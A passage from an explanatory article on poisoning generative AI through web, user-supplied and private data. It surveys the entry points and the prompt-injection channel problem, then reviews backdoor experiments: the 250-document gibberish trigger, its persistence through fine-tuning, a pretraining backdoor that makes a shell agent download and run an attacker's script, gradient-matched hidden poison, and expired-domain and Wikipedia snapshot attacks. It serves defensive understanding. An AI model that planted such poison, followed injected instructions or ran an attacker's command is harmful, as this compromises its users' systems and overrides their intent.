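# Poisoning generative AI through user-supplied and private data

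## How data from outsiders reaches a generative model

A generative AI system produces text, images or code in response to a request. Most text systems run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. The trained model also uses text it receives when answering a request, such as search results or a company's files. Outsiders write much of both kinds of text, and some of them want to change the model's answers. Data poisoning means adding or altering data that a model trains on or uses when answering, in order to change its behaviour.

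Some of this data is user-generated content, meaning text or media that members of the public post on a site they do not run, such as comments, reviews and wiki edits. Some of it sits in private datasets, such as mailboxes, support tickets and internal documents. Outsiders cannot read these datasets freely, but anyone can add text to them by emailing a company or opening a support ticket.

### Training and answering

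Training runs in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses mostly text from the web. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Nothing in that sum records who wrote the passage or why. A planted sentence changes the weights by the same rule as a sentence from an encyclopedia.

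Generative models train on more text than anyone can read beforehand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers therefore scrape text from the web, often from the same source. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It traces all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open sets, to the same archive.

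Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task, style or domain. Each example typically pairs a request with a good reply. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations usually gather these pairs from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and have trouble vetting them.

Preference tuning is fine-tuning on judgements of which answers are better. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people compared answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. With this method, a dishonest judgement can affect the language model only by distorting the reward model first. Products can also collect judgements from their users through upvote and downvote buttons.

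After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and new data reaches it as inference data, meaning the input it receives when it answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common way to supply this data. A retriever converts the question and every passage in a document store into lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, then adds the passages closest to the question to the model's input. The store is usually a fixed collection whose contents its owner knows.

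A deep-research agent instead runs many searches of the live web on one question and writes a report with citations. Assistant memory consists of notes that an assistant saves from one session and reads in later ones, so a sentence that entered a conversation in March can still affect an answer in June.

### Why a perimeter fits badly

A company that makes conventional software restricts who can change its code. Everyone else can use the program or look for a bug to exploit, but they cannot edit it, and many security practices exist to enforce that restriction. In machine learning, restricting access to the code is not enough, because data does part of the code's job. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad, explains that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate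 the logic.

Roughly speaking, anyone who can write text that a model will later take in may change that model. For a model trained on the web, nobody could list all of these people. INSS, an Israeli security think tank, adds that a poisoning operation may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, without breaching anything.

A further problem is that a model receives data and instructions through the same channel when it answers. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. SS7, a 1980s standard, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

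Databases have a similar defence against SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a field, such as one for a name, and a carelessly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine always treats the field's contents as data.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models do not separate instructions from data. Both reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and it uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds privileges that the attacker lacks, and the attacker's text can influence how it uses them. On this view, developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

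Access control is still useful for a company's document store, which has a list of permitted writers. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) criticize research on poisoned stores for generally assuming that the attacker is already on that list, which is often unrealistic for a proprietary or curated collection.

Cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, also help. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a listed domain and serve different content from it. If the publisher also posts hashes of the original content, anyone who downloads the data can detect the change. Hashes don't help detect a malicious comment that was already on the page when the publisher computed the hash.

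### Where outsiders can write

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning, preference optimisation, RAG ingestion and memory updates among the points where poisoning can occur. Sorted by the kind of data rather than by stage, the entry points look like this:

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
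|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can run a site, edit a wiki or post a comment | Stored in the weights once a model has trained on the page | Retrain without the text; deleting the page protects only later crawls |
| Contributed datasets | Crowdworkers, open-source contributors, owners of web addresses that the dataset lists | Stored in the weights | Remove the examples and repeat the training stage that used them |
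| Ratings and chat logs | Any user of the product, if the provider trains on them | Stored in the weights | Discard the suspect feedback and repeat the preference tuning, reward model included |
| Private fine-tuning sets | Staff and contractors; customers whose messages become examples | Stored in the weights | Return to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat with clean examples |
| Company document stores | Staff with edit rights; outsiders whose emails, forms or files the system indexes | Only while the text is in the store | Delete or correct the document and update the index |
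| Assistant memory | The user; outsiders, if the assistant saves notes from their pages or files | Across sessions, while the note exists | Delete the note and any later notes that rest on it |
| Live search results | Anyone who can post on a page that the search engine returns | Only while the page, or the search engine's copy of it, carries the text | Remove the text at the site, or block the source |

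*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes training stages by the access an attacker needs. An outsider can reach pretraining by publishing on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to a later component of the pipeline. That access can be very easy to get. If a provider trains on feedback, every user with a downvote button has some. In its guidance, the NSA asks developers to handle user feedback to the same security standard as training data, presumably for this reason.

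The last two columns matter more to a defender. Poisoned text that a model only consults stops working once someone removes it. For text already in the weights, Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. They discuss these as ways to remove people's private records, but the methods apply equally well to poison. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to cancel the influence of particular records, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. INSS rates unlearning and the other repairs available after training as immature and costly.

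How much training a developer has to redo depends on the stage at which the poisoned data entered. After a bad fine-tuning run, the developer still has the previous model, but poisoned pretraining data may force them to retrain from scratch. In either case, someone must first identify the bad data, which requires provenance, meaning a record of where each piece of data came from, who could write to it and when it changed.

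Inference data can also become training data. For example, an assistant might quote a planted sentence from a web page in a chat. If the provider later trains on its chat logs, that sentence enters the training data, and deleting the original page won't remove it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and injection

The NIST taxonomy classifies an attack on a generative system by the stage it targets, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. The goals are to disrupt a service (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), extract information (privacy), or get round restrictions on use (misuse). Cyber agencies have adopted the taxonomy. For example, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* maps its own list of risks onto it.

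Most of the attacks that matter for user-supplied data target integrity and require either training data control or resource control. With training data control, an attacker can insert or modify training samples. With resource control, an attacker can modify documents or web pages that the system takes in while it runs. A forum comment can give its writer both capabilities, because it can be collected as training data and also retrieved by a running system.

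Some attacks through training data create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a word or phrase that unlocks answers the model would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim or a brand in ordinary use, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues test it on pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, by planting text that favours one of them. Anyone who asks the model about aircraft can see the effect, but it is hard to distinguish from a preference the model learned from honest sources.

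Indirect prompt injection targets a model that has already been trained. An attacker hides instructions in the data the model processes at inference, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model approves it.

In another version of the example, the candidate hides nothing and gives no orders but claims a degree she does not have, and the model scores her higher. This is still poisoning in the sense used here, because she altered data the model consults so that the result would change. It is not injection, because the model did what the recruiter asked, using a false document. A CV, web page or email can also combine injection with false claims.

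The literature has no settled terminology for planting a document in a RAG store. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with the training stage, so they classify this attack as indirect prompt injection, though they call it "knowledge base poisoning". Their example, PoisonedRAG, adds a few texts to a store so that the system gives an attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. That goal does not require a hidden command, since a well-placed false statement could also achieve it.

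A filter that searches documents for instructions will not catch the false degree. Neither would a language-model counterpart of SS7, with commands and content in separate channels. It would stop the hidden order in the CV, but the false degree would arrive through the content channel, where a CV belongs, and would work as before. Similarly, parameterised queries do not stop anyone from entering a false address in a database. The missing boundary between data and instructions therefore explains injection well but accounts for only part of the poisoning problem.

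### One comment, two routes

Take a comment in a forum thread about Mexican food in Austin, Texas. It recommends a restaurant that does not exist.

Graf and colleagues lay out the stages the comment must pass through to enter a future training set. The site has to accept it. A crawler has to visit the page, although many sites turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file (a list of pages to leave alone), rate limits or legal terms. The comment must be in the page code that the crawler saves, and it must survive the tool that strips out menus and boilerplate to leave plain text. The text must then pass rules about length, odd symbols and repetition, a language check, and a classifier that scores quality. Graf and colleagues put the chance of passing every stage at a little over one in a thousand crawled pages.

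Whatever survives goes into pretraining, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on other material, which may weaken the effect. Somebody can ask about restaurants in Austin and receive the invented name only after the model is released. A single mention among trillions of tokens would probably have no useful effect, so an attacker using this route needs many mentions. The attacker in the study's threat model therefore uses automated commenting software to spread text across many sites, without knowing which pages a crawler will save.

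Outsiders' text can reach an answer by a shorter route when the model searches the web. For example, when a user asks a deep-research agent for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, a coordinating program plans the work and other parts of the system run the searches. If a search returns the thread with the planted sentence, the agent receives either the whole page or just the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. The planted sentence can make up a third or more of a snippet, but in a full thread it is mixed in with everyone else's comments, and the system may cut the page off before reaching it. The model then selects what to use and writes the report.

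Zhang and colleagues emulated this case by attaching a 12-word recommendation for an imaginary restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread. Co-STORM, an open research agent, recommended the restaurant alongside real ones and cited the thread. The attacker needs a page that keeps turning up for many versions of the same question, not a large volume of content. Anyone can look for such a page with a search engine.

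Receiving the text, citing its page and repeating its claim are different events, and Zhang and colleagues count them separately. The exposure rate is how often the system receives the planted text, and the mention rate is how often its answer names what the text promotes. Their runs contained no mention without exposure, so

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}].$$

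The first factor depends mostly on the search engine and the topic, and the second mostly on how the agent handles what it receives. A low mention rate can therefore mean that the agent is hard to fool, or only that the search rarely returned the page.

If a moderator deletes the comment next week, the restaurant drops out of new reports as soon as the search engine refreshes its copy. An archive that crawled the page before the deletion still holds the comment, and a developer may train a model on it a year later.

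### What the evidence can show

Researchers study these routes with quite different methods, and a result from one does not carry over to another.

In a training experiment, researchers mix a known amount of poison into the data, train a model and compare it with a clean one. No other method gives such direct evidence that the poison caused the change. But because the researchers add the poison themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether an outsider could have done so. The models also tend to be small. Those of Graf and colleagues have between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. The poison rate, the share of the dataset that is poisoned, also needs a unit, such as words or documents. If a 2,000-word page includes a poisoned 40-word comment, 2% of its words are poisoned, but a count by documents treats the whole page as poisoned.

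Pipeline measurements estimate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set. Graf and colleagues did this without posting anything online. They replaced real comments in saved pages with planted text and ran the pages through open-source extraction and filtering tools. Their estimates apply to those tools, and the probability may be higher or lower at companies that keep their filters secret. The estimates also don't measure how the planted text affects a model.

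An emulated attack runs a real system on altered input. Zhang and colleagues built software that intercepts search results and adds the planted text only when the agent has retrieved the target page by itself. This avoids exaggerating the attacker's exposure and leaves the live web unchanged. The emulation does not account for moderators, who might delete the planted comment. It also does not work on commercial products that retrieve pages on the company's own servers. For OpenAI's and Google's research agents, Zhang and colleagues could only count which sources the reports cited, which measures the opportunity for attack rather than its success.

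Observed cases, by contrast, show that someone tried to plant a claim, and sometimes that a commercial product repeated it with moderation, ranking and filters in place. They rarely include a clean comparison, so it can be hard to prove that the planted text caused the answer. They also don't give a success rate, because failed attempts and undetected successes aren't counted.

Tests of a defence measure how many of a chosen set of attacks it stops and how much it worsens ordinary answers. How useful such a test is depends on the attacks chosen. A filter that catches every planted text written before it existed may do much worse against an attacker who can try out new wordings on it.

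## How many poisoned documents it takes to change a pretrained model

An attacker who publishes on the web can add text to a future training set but cannot remove anyone else's. Training sets keep growing. If poison works only above a certain share of the data, a model trained on a hundred times as much text needs a hundred times as much poison, and the largest models are the hardest to attack. If a fixed number of documents is enough, extra clean text gives no protection. Researchers have tested which is true by training models from scratch on data they poisoned.

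### The 250-document experiment

The best-known test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommended for making the most of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

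The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by a short made-up tag that served as the trigger. After the tag came 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which read as gibberish. A model that learns the pattern writes normally until the tag appears and then produces nonsense. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because a site owner could put the tag on a page to make a model useless whenever it retrieves that page. The attack is also convenient to study because the gibberish shows up during pretraining, whereas a planted habit of writing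 insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after someone has fine-tuned the model to write code.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and a perplexity of 100 means a typical token had a probability of about 1%. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the tag, and compared the two perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text is noticeably degraded at that level.

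With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. In the charts that Anthropic published alongside the paper, the smallest model, with 600 million weights, was if anything the hardest to poison. With 250 documents, the attack took effect last on that model and produced a final increase of about 240, compared with roughly 400 or more for the three larger models. With 500 documents, all four finished between about 355 and 460.

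The share of the data that this represents is tiny. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. (The average exceeds the 400 to 900 tokens in the recipe, presumably because the models' own tokenizer breaks the gibberish into more pieces.) The smallest training set in the study was the half-sized one for the 600-million-weight model, with 6 billion tokens. The poison rates by tokens for the smallest and largest sets are

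$$\frac{420{,}000}{6\ \text{billion}} = 0.007\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The rate falls by a factor of more than 40, and the attack still works.

### Count against share

The large model also gets more clean text than the small one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The half-sized and double-sized training sets vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. For the 600-million-weight model, the tagged output broke down after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text.

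Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published intermediate versions from the training run. Souly's team resumed training the model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, the backdoor had similar success rates across runs, although the runs with lower poison rates had used far more clean text by then.

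The number of poisoned documents needed is not universal. In another Pythia test, the researchers packed the poison into a few batches, the groups of examples that the training program processes before each adjustment of the weights. The German backdoor took hold after about four fully poisoned batches, whether they came early, midway or late in training. At 1,024 sequences a batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned passages. Batches with a higher density of poison needed more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the pattern. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered across batches, so by this reasoning the attacker would need fewer of them.

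Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch shifts the weights. Lowering the rate from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number from 20 to 90.

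Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from extra clean text. That can't fully explain why the extra text matters so little, because the number of poisoned documents needed also held steady when the data grew but the model stayed the same size. The trigger's rarity probably matters too, because the tag appears almost only in poisoned passages. Adding a billion clean tokens reduces the poisoned share of the data but adds no examples of normal text following the tag.

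If this is right, the number of poisoned documents needed for belief manipulation may not stay constant as the amount of clean data grows. Clean text about printers includes opinions on which brand is better, so more of it means more evidence against the planted claim. The 250-document experiment did not test this kind of attack.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on models of four sizes, with the amount of poison set as a share of tokens. One series used gibberish as the poison, and another used text switched into French. Sensitivity to the poison depended on both model size and training progress, and the curves fitted to the results shifted as training went on. A number of poisoned documents that holds for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights may therefore change outside that range.

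### Can 250 documents corrupt any model for good?

The finding comes from models with at most 13 billion weights, but TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". The model in NIST's example has 520 billion weights, 40 times as many. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues, and whether it applies to more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. Earlier researchers had found these behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

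"Corrupt" is also too strong a word for what the 250 documents did, because the poisoned models wrote normally unless the tag appeared. A user who never types or retrieves the tag would never see the effect.

Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoors were permanent. They did not put the 72 gibberish models through the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product, but they did test the German backdoor with further training. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They also ran what they call simulated alignment, training on 2,000 examples in which someone asks a question in German and the model answers in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero, with or without general instruction training beforehand.

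This last test favours the defender, because the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour directly. A developer who does not know what the poison does cannot write such examples on purpose. Ordinary training will still cover some planted behaviours. For instance, developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with them has to survive that training.

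### Which behaviours outlast fine-tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested survival more directly in an earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the restaurant experiment. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. That is 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly's documents.

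Each poisoned document looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, in the format of one of five existing models. None of these formats matched the one the researchers later used for their own chatbots, since a real attacker would not know that format. They then applied two rounds of clean training, first supervised fine-tuning on good replies and then direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

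They counted a behaviour as persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. Of the four behaviours they planted, three persisted:

- **Gibberish after a trigger** persisted most strongly. The poisoned chatbots produced nonsense for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their answers were as fluent as those of clean models.
- **Prompt leaking** made the model repeat the text it had received, which may include a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, the trigger extracted more text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models.
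- **Belief manipulation** covered preferences between 50 pairs of products and false answers to 50 factual comparisons. On new wordings of the questions, the models shifted towards the planted side in both groups. One with 7 billion weights stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California.
- **Jailbreaking**, or making the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist. The poisoned chatbots gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

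The jailbreaking result is less reassuring than it looks. The chatbots often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the poisoning had still affected them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn to answer a dangerous request coherently, in which case a stronger model might learn to do so.

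Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack, which still survived both rounds of later training at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The gibberish backdoor therefore outlasted ordinary chat training, while the German backdoor in the other study nearly vanished. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the amount of poison and the content of the later training. The content of the later training probably matters a great deal, since nothing in Zhang's chat data was aimed at gibberish after a tag.

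### Poison that makes an agent run a command

An agent that acts for an attacker on somebody's computer would be more dangerous than a model that outputs gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study from October 2026, tests whether pretraining poison alone can produce such an agent. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks to turn each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker controls that server, so they can rewrite the script long after the model's release.

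The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented chat transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that mention the link between trigger and command as a fact. Declarations worked far better, with a success rate of 92.7% against 3.2% for demonstrations in the largest model with its stronger trigger. The proposed explanation is that later chat training overwrites a pattern of response but not a learned fact, which the model can then act on in a format it never saw in the poison. The study does not test this explanation directly. The result matters to anyone who filters data, because declarations have no chat formatting to search for.

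There were also two kinds of trigger. One was a run of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything further. These are the success rates for declarations after all the later training, with the range over three training runs:

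| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters in a message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. The researchers justify this by noting that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. The largest model produced the command in 50.9% of attempts for file paths and 1.8% for rare characters. If the 1.8% were spread evenly over prompts, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of them, since $1-(1-0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$. The actual figure of 10.5% means the backdoor fired repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

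The later training did little to remove the backdoor. For file paths in the largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% at the end. The rate was much lower right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore easily have underestimated the problem. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

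The gap between the two triggers should be read with some caution, because the kind of task changed along with the trigger. The file-path prompts were setup requests, and an example in the study asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer. The rare-character prompts were unrelated shell tasks, and the researchers had deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison caused it. But the trigger-free controls for the poisoned models used general shell tasks and the rare-character tasks, and did not include setup requests with the company's name removed from the path. Some of the 92.7% may therefore be a response to setup requests in general.

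### Does 250 work for the agent?

The study's main results used a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. The study also trained models with only 250 poisoned documents, in five combinations of size and trigger, and the success rate was 0.0% in all five.

The agent study's documents are much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, so the two aren't quite comparable by document count. They average about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match by volume. In that run, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of rare-character prompts after all the later training, and never when the trigger was absent. In a run with 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%, despite twenty times as much poison. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference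 is probably noise, and much of the 1.4% might be too.

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains all of these results. A model with 1.7 billion weights reached 20.8% on rare characters with 50,000 poisoned documents in a training set of 40 billion tokens. In the main experiment, a model of the same size was trained on ten times as many poisoned documents at four times the poison rate, yet none of its three runs exceeded 9.4%. Because results vary so much between runs, researchers would need many more runs to establish a law for this behaviour like the one Souly and colleagues propose for gibberish.

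The effect of model size is also unsettled. Attack success rose with size in every configuration of the main agent experiment, and the researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, whose poison favours one brand over another, found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, with about 40% remaining at 65 million weights and under 15% at 1.3 billion. Perhaps the results differ because the studies planted different behaviours, since ordinary fine-tuning data has little to do with an obscure trigger. Neither study tested a model above 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

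The agent study has other limits that its authors acknowledge. The payload was one fixed string, so the results do not cover an agent that composes a new attack to suit the machine, or a coding assistant that slips subtle flaws into each project. The study also left out the stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning. An attack counted as successful if the command appeared in the model's output. A language model judged 98.5% of a sample of the file-path commands to be runnable as written, but a real product might ask its user for permission before running anything.

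### Poison that never shows the behaviour

In all the experiments so far, the target behaviour appears somewhere in the poisoned text, at least as a description, so a defender who knew what to look for could search for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither had appeared as such in the training data. They intended this as a protective measure that would let a publisher plant a secret in a dataset and later check whether somebody's model had trained on it.

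The method relies on how training works. Each passage moves the weights in a particular direction, given by a list of numbers called a gradient. The researchers computed the gradient that the secret prompt and response would produce, then searched for other text whose gradient points the same way. In symbols, they looked for a poison text $x^{(p)}$ that maximises

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L^{(s)},\ \nabla_\theta L^{(p)}(x^{(p)})\big)$$

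where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L^{(s)}$ is the training loss on the secret response given its prompt, and $L^{(p)}$ is the loss on the poison. A cosine of 1 would mean that the poison pushes the weights in exactly the same direction as the secret. Text comes in whole tokens and cannot change by small degrees, so the search worked on probabilities over tokens and converted these into actual tokens at the end.

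Models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights learned the secrets with less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned. A model counted as having learned a secret if the tokens of the secret response ranked among its most likely next tokens, typically the top 20 of about 49,000. For the largest model, the probability of a match that good by chance was below $10^{-55}$. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poison, but the test is easier to pass than getting the model to output something harmful. Larger models were more sensitive to the poison, and poison made with a model of one size also worked on the others.

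The method would be awkward for an attacker because it requires the target's tokenizer, some knowledge of its architecture and enough computing power to train a separate model. The resulting text is a jumble of words, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. They did not test whether the secrets survive fine-tuning. The experiment does show that removing every document with a suspect phrase or behaviour does not guarantee protection, because texts that contain neither can cause harm in combination.

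### Who put the poison there

In all these experiments the researchers placed the poison in the finished training set themselves, so their counts say how many poisoned documents a model must train on. An attacker on the web needs to know how many to publish, and that number depends on the inclusion probability:

$$N_{\text{published}} \approx \frac{N_{\text{needed}}}{\Pr[\text{inclusion}]}$$

Graf estimates that a little over one in a thousand crawled pages reaches the training set, so getting 250 documents in would take somewhat fewer than 250,000 pages. The estimate is for planted comments in ordinary language, and pages of random tokens would probably get in less often.

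The gibberish attack needs the fewest documents, but it is also one of the easiest to filter. Zhang and colleagues expect that a perplexity filter might catch it, while their prompt-leaking and belief-manipulation texts, which are in plain English, would probably pass most filters. The agent study's declarations also read like normal documentation, but they had no effect at 250 documents.

Anthropic, discussing its own result, argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text into a training set at all, and much less by the number of examples. An attacker who could guarantee that a single web page would be included could make that page longer.

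## Whether a comment on a web page survives into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that an outsider can get poisoned data into a training set fairly reliably by buying expired domains or by editing Wikipedia at the right moment. Both methods depend on knowing which pages a dataset will draw on. Someone who posts comments around the web doesn't know that, so the chance that a comment is included is much lower and harder to estimate.

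### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Some image datasets list web addresses and captions but leave out the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Everyone who uses such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites, so an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and supply different pictures.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

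The researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset to find out whether people still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target labels in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label for 60% of the targets. Finally, they searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no sign of a real attack.

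The Wikipedia method relies on timing. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot. The program copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict most articles' copy times to within about half an hour. Using these predictions and records of how quickly editors undo changes, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers did not edit any articles, and they expect that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures. An attacker would also have to guess which snapshot a developer will choose. Dolma 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, according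 to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained on that dataset.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the dataset maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool that checks the hashes. Checking the hashes stops the attack but discards a lot of good data, since even resizing a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional for this reason. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

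The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimate that editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, the archive that supplies most pretraining text. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editors who review changes across the web.

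### Following a comment through the pipeline

Graf and colleagues call their method for estimating the inclusion probability HALFLIFE. It multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

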